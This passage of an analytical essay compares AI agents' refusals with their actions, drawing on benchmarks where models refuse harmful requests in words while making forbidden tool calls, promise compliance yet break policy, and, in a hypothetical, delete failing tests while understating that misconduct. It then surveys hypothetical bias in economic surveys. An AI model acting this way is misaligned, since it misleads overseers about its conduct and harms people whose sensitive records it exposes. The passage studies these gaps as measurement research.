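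Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted how often this happens. In February 2026, they gave six models simulated jobs in six regulated fields, including finance, law and medicine, with tools that could reach sensitive records. Each model received harmful requests under three sets of standing instructions: one neutral, one stressing safety and one encouraging tool use. Software checked every tool call against fixed rules and searched the final message for a refusal. The table gives percentages of the runs with harmful requests, about 750 for each model and set of instructions.

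| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | Safety | Tool use | Refusal plus forbidden call: neutral | Safety | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

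Even under the safety instructions, 219 runs (about 5 percent) included both a refusal and a forbidden call. The rates are higher as a share of refusals. When tool use was encouraged, 79 percent of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7 percent of Claude's.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. The software scored only the last message, after all the tool calls, so a model might have fetched the records and then declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira reasonably still count this as a failure, because a real query would already have gone through. The rules also flagged 3.8 percent of runs with legitimate requests, and 14.2 percent of such runs for DeepSeek.

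The published figures allow a rough test of Campbell's order for GPT-5.2 with tool use encouraged.

| | No forbidden call | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses in words | 55 | 211 |
| Does not refuse | about 65 | about 425 |

More than half of the runs without a forbidden call also had no refusal. These runs are in the bottom left cell, which should be nearly empty if holding back the call is harder than refusing in words. The software may have missed some refusals, and a model can also hold back by asking the user a question. GPT-5.2 held back in 21 percent of the runs where it refused and about 13 percent of those where it didn't, so its refusals were almost useless for predicting its actions. Under the same instructions, Claude held back in 93 percent of the runs where it refused and roughly half of those where it didn't, so its refusals did help predict its actions.

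### Thirty models and five languages

In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of 30 models on 108 unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. They varied the language, the social pressure in the request and the standing instructions, and completed 194,368 runs. In 16,822 of these, the model made a substantive tool call, meaning one that could change something and wasn't empty. A judge model classified 86 percent of those runs as plain compliance and 8.57 percent, or about 1,440, as a harmful call accompanied by a refusal or an ethical objection.

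Bonás and colleagues' 8.57 percent is a share of the runs in which a model acted, so it isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's 79 percent, which is a share of refusals. About 176,600 runs contained no tool call. If at least half of those were refusals, fewer than 2 percent of all refusals came with a harmful call.

The share also varied widely between models, from 50 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 38 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to zero for six models. Three others made no substantive calls. The two Llama models accounted for about half of all the cases. When the researchers replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69 percent of those that came with a refusal or objection changed something.

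The exact rate depends on the judge. One of the researchers labeled 83 Portuguese cases by hand. Where the judge had marked a harmful call as accompanied by a refusal or objection, the researcher agreed only two-thirds of the time. Adjusting for the judge's errors gives a rate of 12.9 percent, with an interval from 4.9 to 24.1 percent.

If the order of difficulty is the same for every model, more cautious models should make fewer harmful calls and should refuse or object more often in the calls they still make. The three Llama models fit this pattern, but the others mostly don't. GPT-4.1 mini made 413 substantive calls and objected in just one, while Llama 3.1 8B made 1,603 and objected in about 600. Across the 27 models that made any substantive calls, the rank correlation between the number of calls and the share with an objection is about .27, whereas it should be negative if the order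 is shared. This is only weak evidence against Campbell, because several models made very few calls.

### Recognizing a risk and acting on it

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models released between 2023 and 2025 on 328 risky situations, using three tasks that seem to increase in difficulty. When asked about a short description of the risk, the models recognized it more than 98 percent of the time. They spotted it in a full record of an agent's steps 78 percent of the time, but acted safely in the same situation only 13 percent of the time.

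That last drop is partly due to Tang and colleagues choosing situations in which agents had already acted dangerously, which lowers the rate of safe action. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed both of the easier tests. Falling averages also don't establish Campbell's order, which requires models to act safely mainly in the cases where they also recognize the danger.

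*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' judgments and choices in 60 situations where an action was possible but against the stated policy. In one version, the model judged whether to allow or block the action. In the other, it chose what to do next, without carrying anything out. In all 60 cases, Gemma 3 27B correctly judged that the action should be blocked, yet gave it a higher probability than the alternatives when choosing what to do. Mistral Small 3.2 did the same in 35 cases and Qwen3 32B in 16.

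The researchers then altered the models' internal states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Some changes reliably pushed a model's judgment toward "block", but at a standard strength they moved its preference between actions only 1.0 to 3.6 percent as far as changes designed to affect the action directly. The models' internal states still contained information about the policy while they chose an action. A simple classifier trained on the states during judgment could tell allowed from forbidden cases from the states during action choice, scoring .76 to .88, where .50 is chance.

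Campbell's account does not easily explain this result. If one disposition produces both the judgment and the act, strengthening it should shift both. However, Chen and colleagues looked for the change that shifted the judgment most efficiently, and that change may have altered the choice of word without affecting any underlying evaluation.

However, adding the verdict "block" to the text the model reads strongly shifted its choice of action. A written judgment can affect conduct even when the internal state behind it barely does. This may also be why questions changed behavior so much in Kocielnik and colleagues' same-session runs. Similarly, to make an agent safer, Tang and colleagues had the same model review each proposed action separately and return its objections to the agent, which raised GPT-4o's rate of safe action from 9 to 72 percent.

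### When every agent promises to comply

A promise can be so easy to make that every model makes it. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent behaves the same way after its operator replaces the underlying model. They first asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Then they described a workplace dilemma with several options, let the agent choose, and pushed back on its choice. Another model rated the agent's stated commitment from 1 to 5.

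| Model | Commitment of 4 or 5 | Average rating | Complied after pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100% | 4.90 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 4.94 | 94.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 4.98 | 97.1% |

Every agent professed strong commitment in every run, including the runs in which it went on to break the policy. This is a ceiling effect, in which a question is so easy to answer favorably that the answers no longer separate anyone. The "gap" that Kang and colleagues report, 2.9 to 6.2 percent, is therefore simply the rate of non-compliance. An operator who relied on the promises would have noticed no difference between the models, although Gemma complied reliably more often than GLM. (The compliance was verbal too, since the agents only picked options from a list.)

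The finer ratings may contain a little information, since the three models rank in the same order by average rating as by compliance. But with only three models, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

In the Rasch model, the information in a yes-or-no answer is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a yes. A question that 99 percent of people answer favorably therefore provides about 25 times less information than one that splits them evenly. The variance of a yes-or-no act has the same formula, so acts that nearly everyone or nearly nobody performs also provide little information. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, compared three theories, in which the link between attitude and behavior strengthens as acts get harder, weakens, or follows a curve. The Rasch model implies a curve that peaks at moderate difficulty.

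An operator could ask harder questions than whether an agent follows policy, such as whether it would do so if its manager objected, the company stood to lose its largest client and nobody would check. Kang and colleagues suggest that questions about particular scenarios might separate the models better, but they didn't test any. Models may well promise to comply in those scenarios too.

Ceiling effects can also distort comparisons of conduct. In the GAP benchmark, the share of Claude's runs without a forbidden call varied by only 21 percentage points between instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira take this as a sign that Claude's safety comes largely from training, but the share was already close to 100 percent and had little room to rise. On the Rasch scale it moved 1.9 units, compared with 1.7 for Kimi and 1.4 for Grok, so Claude was no less sensitive to its instructions than they were.

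### Difficulty without embarrassment

An owner who turns guests away has to face an awkward moment. As far as anyone knows, no such discomfort makes one kind of refusal harder than another for a language model. The Rasch model still applies, because its difficulty parameter, δ, only measures how much a situation lowers the odds of an act. Anything that makes a language model more likely to make the forbidden call therefore raises the difficulty of not making it. Instructions that encourage tool use could do this, as could training that rewards finished tasks.

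This use of "difficulty" explains something only if difficulty is roughly the same across models, and the GAP data only partly support that. Under neutral instructions, all six models made the fewest forbidden calls in employment and legal work, but the order of the other fields varied. IT infrastructure was the worst field for four of the models but the third safest for GPT-5.2. Encouraging tool use made forbidden calls more common in five models, while DeepSeek made far fewer tool calls of any kind and so became safer. Under the safety instructions, legal work also produced 108 of the 219 cases that combined a refusal with a forbidden call. Explaining this by saying that legal language makes it especially easy to refuse in words would be the kind of after-the-fact excuse that Campbell's critics objected to.

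Cartagena and Teixeira propose a different explanation. Developers have mostly trained models to refuse in text, and the process that selects tool calls may be partly separate, so the training doesn't fully carry over. In some runs, GPT-5.2 blanked out personal details in its message but included them in full in its tool call. Separate processes would also explain why GPT-5.2's refusals barely predicted its tool calls, and why Chen and colleagues could shift models' judgments without shifting their actions.

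But the safety instructions increased the share of runs without a forbidden call in all six models, by 15 to 42 percentage points, so written guidance does affect tool use. Cartagena and Teixeira also cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found mismatches between words and deeds in more than 30 percent of cases. That study used only text, so a divide between text and tool use can't explain those mismatches. Some models may also misjudge what a call will do. Before one forbidden call, Claude reasoned that the system's own access controls would stop anything improper.

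On present evidence, separate training explains the pattern better than a single disposition facing two levels of difficulty, mainly because the order varies so much between models. Training a model only to withhold forbidden tool calls could help test this. The model should also refuse more often in words if a single disposition controls both behaviors, whereas its verbal refusals should stay largely unchanged if the processes are separate.

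## Hypothetical bias in surveys of what people would pay

Economists have measured, in dollars, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. They often need to value things that nobody sells, so they ask people what they would pay. For example, a government can work out the cost of cleaning a river, but the clean water has no market price. It is a public good, meaning that everyone nearby benefits whether or not they pay, so no company can charge for it. In *The Value of Clean Air*, Katz and Sterner (1990) studied what consumers would pay for less gasoline vapor at filling stations and concluded that the benefits far exceeded the cost.

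In the most common kind of survey, called contingent valuation, researchers describe a good and a way of paying for it, such as a tax. They then ask respondents how much they would pay, or whether they would pay a given price. In a choice experiment, respondents choose among several versions of a good with different features and prices. The answers to both kinds of survey are called stated preferences.

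These surveys were bitterly disputed after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Most Americans would never visit the polluted coast, but many might still have paid something to keep it clean, and only a survey could estimate that loss. The State of Alaska commissioned one, and economists working for Exxon attacked the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the rules for damage claims, appointed a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. In 1993 the panel concluded that careful surveys could give courts a reasonable starting point, but it shared the worry that respondents exaggerate and recommended cautious methods, including a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost. Critics were not satisfied. *Misleading quantification*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that respondents lose nothing by being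 wrong and so have little reason to try to be accurate.

### Comparing answers with payments

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or choose and what they do when the choice is binding. To measure it, researchers offer two groups the same good and ask both the same question, but only one group has to pay. They divide the average stated value by the average actual value. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means people say they would pay twice as much as they do.

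Bohm (1972), in *Estimating the demand for public goods*, ran the first well-known experiment of this type. He asked people in Stockholm what they would pay to see a new television program, using five approaches. The payment rules gave some groups a reason to name too little and others a reason to name too much, but Bohm concluded that economists had probably exaggerated the risk of such strategic answers. He also asked people who would not have to pay, and they named higher amounts on average.

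Even a simple experiment can be hard to interpret. In 1987, Dickie and colleagues compared what people said they would pay for pints of strawberries with what people paid when they could buy some, and reported that the two agreed. Harrison and Rutström later reexamined the data and found mixed results. On average, the hypothetical values were 58 percent higher than the real ones.

Yes-or-no questions add a complication, because the share of people who say yes isn't a value in dollars. In 1995, Cummings, Harrison and Rutström asked people, including members of a church group, about buying an electric juicer. If people's true values for a juicer were spread evenly between $0 and $20 and everyone overstated by 35 percent, stated values would be spread evenly between $0 and $27.

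| Price in the question | Would really buy | Say they would buy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 75% | 81% | 1.1 |
| $10 | 50% | 63% | 1.3 |
| $18 | 10% | 33% | 3.3 |

People exaggerate equally in every row, but a researcher who asks only about the $18 price will find that more than three times as many people say yes as actually buy. A ratio of yes answers therefore measures something different from a ratio of dollar values, and some reviews have mixed the two.

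The group who pay don't always reveal their true values, though researchers usually assume they do. Someone who can enjoy a public good after others have paid for it may contribute less than it is worth to them, which makes the ratio of stated to actual payments too high. People may also pay extra for a good cause because giving makes them feel good. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, add that participants in environmental experiments mostly pay with money the researchers gave them, which may be easier to part with than their own.

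### How much people overstate

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), found a median ratio of hypothetical to real values of 1.35. It used 83 observations from 28 studies, and included only studies that gave the hypothetical and real-payment groups the same question format and reported in money what people would pay. The ratio is much lower than the factor of two or three by which economists have widely believed people overstate values. In 2001, List and Gallet pooled 29 studies and found that hypothetical values were about three times as large as real ones.

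The mean was 2.60 because a few experiments found very large bias. The ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, and one exceeded 25, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern that explained the extreme cases, but they warned against dismissing them as flukes. Most surveys probably overstate values moderately, but anyone relying on a single survey can't be sure that its bias isn't extreme.

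Extreme values also distorted List and Gallet's finding that bias was greater when people said what they would accept to give something up than when they said what they would pay to get it. Murphy and colleagues point out that only eight observations measured what people would accept, and that two of these, from a single study, had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others. That study also used an auction for the real values and an open-ended question for the hypothetical ones, so the change in format may have caused much of the difference.

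The median of 1.35 is probably too low for an ordinary survey, because some of the 83 observations came from surveys that had already tried to correct the bias. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) collected 462 observations from 87 studies and found a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11. Without the corrected answers, the median was 1.58 and the mean 2.52. Studies that report many results also have more influence on the median. One study supplied 17 of Murphy and colleagues' 83 observations, and when Murphy and colleagues averaged similar results within each study, the median rose to 1.50. So a typical uncorrected survey seems to overstate values by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6, still below the traditional two or three.

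Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the amount stated. Their simplest equation is

ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 ln(stated) + 0.046 [ln(stated)]²,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If people state an average of $2, the equation predicts that they would actually pay $1.76, for a ratio of 1.1. For $10 it predicts $4.90 (a ratio of 2.0), and for $100 it predicts about $32 (a ratio of 3.1). Murphy and colleagues also write that the ratio for a $10 answer is essentially one, but this doesn't match their equation.

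Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because a group that happens to give unusually high answers raises both the stated value and the ratio, even if the good is no more expensive than any other. But Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, also found more bias for higher-valued products, although the ratio for consumer goods overall was only about 1.2.

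More recent work has moved away from a single figure. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 articles that tested choice experiments against real or more realistic choices. Health studies often found negligible bias, significant bias was common in studies of transport and consumer goods, and environmental studies had mixed results. They could not combine the results into one ratio because some researchers had compared market shares, others how many people bought anything, and others how people traded one feature for another. Atozou, Bergeron and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving meta-analyses on hypothetical bias by using separate models* that public and private goods need separate analyses.

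### Public goods and choice formats

Many economists expect more bias for public goods than for private ones, and less bias when people choose between options than when they name an amount. Atozou and colleagues compared their 2020 results with six earlier meta-analyses, whose results conflict on both points.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Bias for public goods, compared with private | Bias in choice formats, compared with others |
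|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet, 2001 | 29 | More | Not tested as a group |
| Little and Berrens, 2004 | 53 | No clear difference | Not tested |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2005 | 28 | More in some models | Less |
| Little and colleagues, 2012 | 96 | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Foster and Burrows, 2017 | 78 | Less | No clear difference |
| Penn and Hu, 2018 | 132 | More | Less |
| Atozou and colleagues, 2020 | 87 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

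Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Two of the meta-analyses tested only whether each study had found a significant bias, not how large it was. Murphy and colleagues counted any yes-or-no question as a choice format, while later researchers used the term mostly for choice experiments. Researchers also mostly use auctions for private goods and referendums for public ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the type of good from the effect of the type of question.

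For public goods, experiments that test both public and private goods are better evidence. In 2012, Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found significant bias when people chose whether to contribute to a wildlife campaign, but none when the choice involved a voucher. Taylor and colleagues had found a similar contrast in 2010. In their study, the bias was not significant for a private good and was significantly larger for planting trees in public spaces. These results suggest that a good's moral appeal matters more than whether it is public. That might explain why the medians in Atozou and colleagues' data are almost identical (1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones), since a public good such as a parking lot has little moral appeal.

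The evidence on choice formats is less clear. In one of Murphy and colleagues' models, the ratio of stated to actual payments was about 40 percent lower, for the same stated value, in studies that used a choice format. But Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which infer a value from choices or rankings, overstated what people would pay for consumer goods more than direct questions did.

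### Why people overstate

Murphy and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had a comprehensive theory of hypothetical bias, and economists still disagree about its cause. Campbell would say that paying is harder than promising to pay, but this doesn't explain why the bias is large for some goods and absent for others.

The simplest explanation is that a hypothetical payment doesn't come out of anyone's budget. A woman who says she would give $50 to save a wetland doesn't have to decide what to give up. She might say the same about nine other causes, though she wouldn't spend $500 on all ten. Choice formats may reduce this problem by showing her the alternatives.

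People may also want to please the interviewer or think well of themselves. Supporting wildlife in a survey lets them feel generous without spending anything, whereas saying yes to a voucher doesn't make them feel generous. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter explain their results this way, and the explanation fits those results well. It fits the juicer result less well, since few people would feel virtuous about wanting a juicer.

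Another possibility is that people don't know what a good is worth to them until they have to decide. *Do people always pay less than they say?* describes a test of this using second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. In some auctions the experimenters assigned each item's value, as if promising to buy it back from the participant for $8. In others, participants had to value the goods themselves, and only then did hypothetical bias appear. So part of the bias seems to arise when people work out their own values, and they don't automatically exaggerate when no money is at stake. But the experiment doesn't separate uncertainty from the wish to look good, because assigning a value removes both.

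If uncertainty contributes to hypothetical bias, hypothetical answers should vary more than real ones. In an addendum to Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis, Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014) found that the standard deviation of real values was about 0.6 times that of hypothetical values. Overstatement alone accounts for some of this difference. If everyone overstated their true value by 35 percent, the ratio would be 0.74 even without any uncertainty. In the 16 observations where Stefani and colleagues could isolate random error, the median ratio of real to hypothetical error was 0.82. Hypothetical answers therefore contained only about 20 percent more random error, which is weak support for the uncertainty explanation.

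Most people have also never put a price on a wetland, though they regularly buy strawberries. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that adding these two factors to earlier statistical models substantially improved their predictions of the bias. This fits Regan and Fazio's results for people who had already tried the puzzles.

### Whether the answer can change anything

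Carson and Groves (2007) argue in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions* that people have no incentive to tell the truth if they are sure that their answers can't affect anything they care about. Economists call a survey consequential when respondents believe that it may affect an outcome they care about, and a question incentive compatible when respondents do best by answering truthfully.

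Suppose a town asks residents to vote on a new park that will cost each household c dollars in tax if the vote passes. A resident values the park at v dollars and has a probability p of casting the deciding vote. On average, voting yes instead of no gains the resident

p(v − c).

Suppose a park would cost a resident $20, and their vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding whether it is built. If the park is worth $30 to them, a yes vote has an expected gain of one cent. If it is worth only $10, a yes vote has an expected loss of one cent. These amounts are tiny, but the truthful vote is better whenever it has some chance of deciding the outcome. If it has no chance, the resident gains nothing from either vote, and economic theory doesn't predict which they will choose.

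Carson and Groves's argument explains why hypothetical answers could be wrong, but not why they are usually too high. People with no incentive to answer accurately might just as well understate what they would pay. The argument therefore has to be combined with one of the other explanations, such as the pleasure of sounding generous.

The payment method also matters. Suppose the town asks residents about a $20 donation instead of a tax. Someone who wants the park might say yes to get the fundraising started, then leave the donating to others. Because this answer is strategic, making the survey more consequential could increase the exaggeration. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) give the usual conditions for a truthful yes-or-no answer: the survey matters, and nobody can avoid paying if the proposal passes.

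Consequences can also lower people's answers. *Conservative dichotomous choice responses in the active policy setting* (2007) considers respondents who suspect that a survey will inform a real policy. Someone who would pay $20 for the park may still vote no, hoping that the town will come back with a cheaper or better plan. The formula leaves out this motive because it assumes that the vote is final.

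*Truth in Consequentiality*, a 2012 paper by Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, tested the theory in a field experiment with decisions that ranged from financially binding to having no direct financial consequences. According to its summary, truthful answers seem possible if respondents think they have "more than a weak chance of influencing policy." Any chance above zero is enough in the theory's formula, but real people seem to need a larger one.

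If Carson and Groves are right, many laboratory experiments overestimate the bias in surveys about real policies. Participants who are certain they will never pay have no reason to answer carefully, but a resident who gets a questionnaire from the town council may well expect it to influence the decision. The objection doesn't apply to surveys about obviously imaginary products, whose respondents have little reason to think their answers matter.

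### One correction for every good

NOAA at one time used a correction factor of two, which halved stated values. But the bias differs too much between goods for a single factor to be reasonable. Suppose a town is considering a shuttle bus and a bird reserve, each costing $12 per household. The invented figures below assume that residents state the bus's value accurately but state three times the reserve's value, because the reserve has more moral appeal.

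| | Shuttle bus | Bird reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated value | $20 | $30 |
| Average true value | $20 | $10 |
| Stated value divided by two | $10 | $15 |
| Cost per household | $12 | $12 |

The true values justify the bus but not the reserve. The uncorrected answers would lead the town to fund both, so it would get one decision wrong. The two ratios average two, but dividing each answer by two would lead the town to reject the bus and fund the reserve, so it would get both decisions wrong.

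Residents also say they would pay more for the reserve than for the bus, although they value the bus more. Dividing every answer by the same number can't fix this because it leaves their order unchanged.

In practice, hypothetical bias seems to be mainly a level error, like Anna's. Murphy and colleagues' equation explained 83 percent of the variance in the logarithm of actual values, so goods with higher stated values generally had higher actual values. But the stated values ranged from 8 cents to $301, and people can easily tell a very cheap good from an expensive one, so this result doesn't show that they would rank two similarly priced goods correctly.

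Choice experiments provide better evidence. Haghani and colleagues found that many studies show bias in the total amount people would pay and in how often they choose to buy at all, but not in how they trade one feature for another. Suppose a three-star bag of coffee is really worth $12 to someone and a four-star bag $14. If she overstates each value by $5 in a survey, she will value the bags at $17 and $19, but the extra star will still be worth $2. A coffee company could use answers like hers to decide whether better beans would be worth the cost, but not to predict how many bags it would sell.

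This evidence concerns the ranking of goods and features, not of people. Most of these experiments can't show whether the people who promise a charity the most also give the most, because the people who answered hypothetically were not the people who paid. This was the case for about 86 percent of Atozou and colleagues' observations.

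## Warnings, certainty questions, oaths and real consequences

No single divisor corrects every survey, so economists have tried to get better answers from each respondent. They warn respondents about hypothetical bias before the question, ask them afterward how sure they are, have them promise to tell the truth, or give them reason to think their answers will have real consequences.

*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), a meta-analysis of 131 studies, compared three of these methods and found that all three significantly reduced the bias. A university announcement of the study, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018), gives the size of each reduction. On average, people said they would spend almost twice what they did spend, so the last column applies the reductions to someone who says they would pay $20 but would really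 pay $10.

| Method | What the respondent sees | Reduction in the gap | Stated value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the question | 0% | $20.00 |
| Cheap talk script | A warning before the question | 41% | $15.90 |
| Certainty question | A follow-up about how sure they are | 99% | $10.10 |
| Consequentiality | A reason to think the answer matters | 95% | $10.50 |

The percentages come from different studies of different goods, so they don't show that a certainty question would work better than a warning in the same survey. Hu is also cautious about the "real" payments, because people made them in experiments and sometimes knew that researchers were watching.

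### Warning people about the bias

Economists usually trace the cheap talk script to *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (Cummings and Taylor, 1999). *Valuing Environmental Damages with Stated Preference Methods* (Cummings and Osborne, 1996), an earlier report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes experiments with such a script in detail. Groups of people, many of them students, earned money in trading games, then voted by secret ballot on whether everyone in the room should give $10 to a cause. In the real version, everyone paid if more than half voted yes. In the hypothetical version, the experimenter asked the group to suppose they were holding such a vote.

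Some of the groups voting hypothetically also heard a two-page script that took about five minutes to read aloud. The experimenter told them that in earlier groups 45 percent had voted yes when the vote was hypothetical and 27 percent when it was real. He suggested that this was because people like to see good things happen but forget that they could spend the money on groceries or a movie. Then he asked them to vote as if they would really have to pay.

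| Cause | Yes votes, hypothetical | Hypothetical with script | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural land in Georgia | 42.6% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Water-safety guide for families in Albuquerque | 46.4% | 34.5% | 29.7% |
| Rainforest in Costa Rica | 68.3% | 48.5% | 48.9% |
| Walking and cycling trail in Atlanta | 21.6% | Not tested | 24.5% |

The script brought the votes close to the real ones for all three causes where the researchers tried it. If we pool those three causes and treat each vote as independent, the remaining bias is about 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −6 to 11. The original bias was 17 to 19 points, so the script clearly helped, though it may not have removed all of the bias.

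The trail would have been the most informative test, but Cummings and Osborne saw no need to use the script there because people showed no hypothetical bias. If the script works by making people consider their budgets, it should not have changed those votes, whereas if it just pushes people toward "no", it would have produced too few yes votes. The wording gives some reason to suspect a push. The experimenter told people that in their place he "wouldn't throw [his] money around" and would vote yes only if he really wanted to spend the money that way. Leaving out the earlier percentages made no difference in Albuquerque (33.9 percent voted yes), but that version still told people in which direction others had erred.

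Later results were weaker. List (2001), in *Do explicit warnings eliminate the hypothetical bias in elicitation procedures?*, tested a similar warning in sports card auctions, but it failed to correct the bids of experienced traders. Other researchers found that such warnings worked only for people facing higher payments. Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2010), in *Preference Elicitation under Oath*, point out that more neutral scripts, which mention that hypothetical and real bids differ without saying which are higher, have sometimes made the bias worse. In their own auction in Paris, they warned bidders that hypothetical offers had been more than five times as high as real ones. Bidders who heard this offered about half as much as those who didn't, but still about three times as much as people who had to pay.

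Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better when the bias is larger, when the good is public, and when researchers combine them with a budget reminder or another correction. The first finding suggests that warnings don't simply lower everyone's answers by the same amount. But part of it may again be an artifact of the calculation, because unusually high answers from the unwarned group would raise both the measured bias and the apparent effect of the warning.

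### Why a warning may act as an instruction to a model

A researcher could warn a language model in the same way, for example by telling it that models often describe themselves as more honest than they are. A search found no direct tests of cheap talk scripts on language models. Experiments with other kinds of added text suggest that such a warning would change the answers but might not improve them.

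Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had language models act as travel assistants and choose between options. They fitted a statistical model of the choices, in which each feature of an option adds to its score and its price subtracts from it. If a view adds 0.6 and each extra euro subtracts 0.02 (invented numbers), the view is worth 0.6/0.02, or €30. This method gave meaningful values for larger language models. The models would pay more after seeing expensive past choices or when serving a business traveler, and less after seeing cheap past choices or when serving a student. A few added words can therefore move a model's stated values up or down, although a travel assistant ought to adjust to its customer.

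Models also pick up preferences that the prompt attributes to people. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), they tended to favor a safe option when it paid out in a currency that people were said to prefer. This tendency weakened but persisted when it lowered the expected payoff. A cheap talk script likewise describes how other people answered and how they should have answered.

A person who hears the warning has a bank balance and spending habits outside the survey, and the warning may remind her to check them. A model might have nothing comparable to check. A warning about boastful models could still make its self-description more modest, because modesty fits a conversation that began with such a warning. This would happen whether or not that model had been boasting.

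Suppose a coding agent deletes failing tests in 30 percent of hard jobs and 2 percent of easy ones, but predicts 10 percent for both. After a warning that models understate their own misconduct, it predicts 30 percent for both. This removes the error on hard jobs but increases the error on easy ones from 8 points to 28, so a researcher who looked only at hard jobs would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked. A real correction would raise the prediction for hard jobs and lower it for easy ones.

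So a fair test needs cases where the model overstates its misconduct, cases where it understates it, and a control group of sessions with the opposite warning, that models exaggerate their misconduct. If the predictions fall after one warning as readily as they rise after the other, the model is following the text. The researcher should measure conduct in sessions with no warning, since Kocielnik and colleagues' same-session results suggest that the warning could change what the model does as well as what it predicts.

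A warning also gives people a reason to stop and think, and that effect may carry over better to language models. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), models were more likely to choose honesty in moral dilemmas when they reasoned before answering. Those dilemmas were also invented, so the result doesn't establish that reasoning makes models describe their own conduct more accurately.

### Asking how sure people are

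In another method, the interviewer leaves the original question unchanged but asks anyone who says yes how sure they are, and the researcher counts the unsure yeses as noes. Patricia Champ and colleagues used a ten-point certainty scale in 1997, and Karen Blumenschein and colleagues used the categories "probably sure" and "definitely sure" in 2008. The reasoning is that people with doubts say yes to a good cause when it costs them nothing, but keep their money when they would have to pay.

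The table below uses invented figures for 100 people who say whether they would pay $20 to protect a wetland. The last column gives the number who would pay if asked for the money, which a real survey can't observe.

| Answer and certainty | People | Would really pay |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, certainty 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Yes, certainty 8–9 | 14 | 9 |
| Yes, certainty 6–7 | 16 | 4 |
| Yes, certainty 1–5 | 12 | 1 |
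| No | 40 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 32 |

Sixty people say yes, almost twice the 32 who would pay. If the researcher counts only yeses with a certainty of 8 or more, 32 remain (18 + 14), the same as the number who would pay. Six of those 32 wouldn't pay, but six of the people now counted as noes would, so the errors cancel. Recoding also improves the individual predictions, reducing the number of people in the wrong category from 30 (29 who say yes but wouldn't pay, and one who says no but would) to 12.

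The cutoff is hard to choose. Counting only a certainty of 10 gives 18 yeses, far too few, and counting 6 or more gives 48, far too many. Recoding can only turn yeses into noes, so a researcher who already knows how many people paid can usually find a cutoff that brings the count close to that number. A new survey may not achieve the 99 percent reduction in Crane's account, because the researcher has to choose the cutoff without knowing how many people would pay.

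People can also be confident and wrong. In *Referenda Under Oath*, Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2017) had people in Paris vote five times on whether each member of their group of five should give €11 to adopt a dolphin. In the real version, one of the five votes, drawn at random, was binding. The researchers treated people who voted the same way every time as confident.

| Voters | Yes votes, hypothetical | Yes votes, real |
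|---|---|---|
| Same vote all five times | 68.4% | 18.3% |
| Changed at least once | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Everyone | 61.0% | 22.3% |

Nearly all the bias came from the confident voters, whose answers certainty recoding would leave unchanged. Of the 60 people in the hypothetical group, 26 voted yes every time. Counting everyone else as a no would still give 43 percent yes, almost double the real figure. Repeating a vote five times within a few minutes isn't the same as feeling sure, so this doesn't directly test certainty questions. But it is evidence against the idea that hypothetical bias comes mainly from undecided people.

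### Letting a model answer "it depends"

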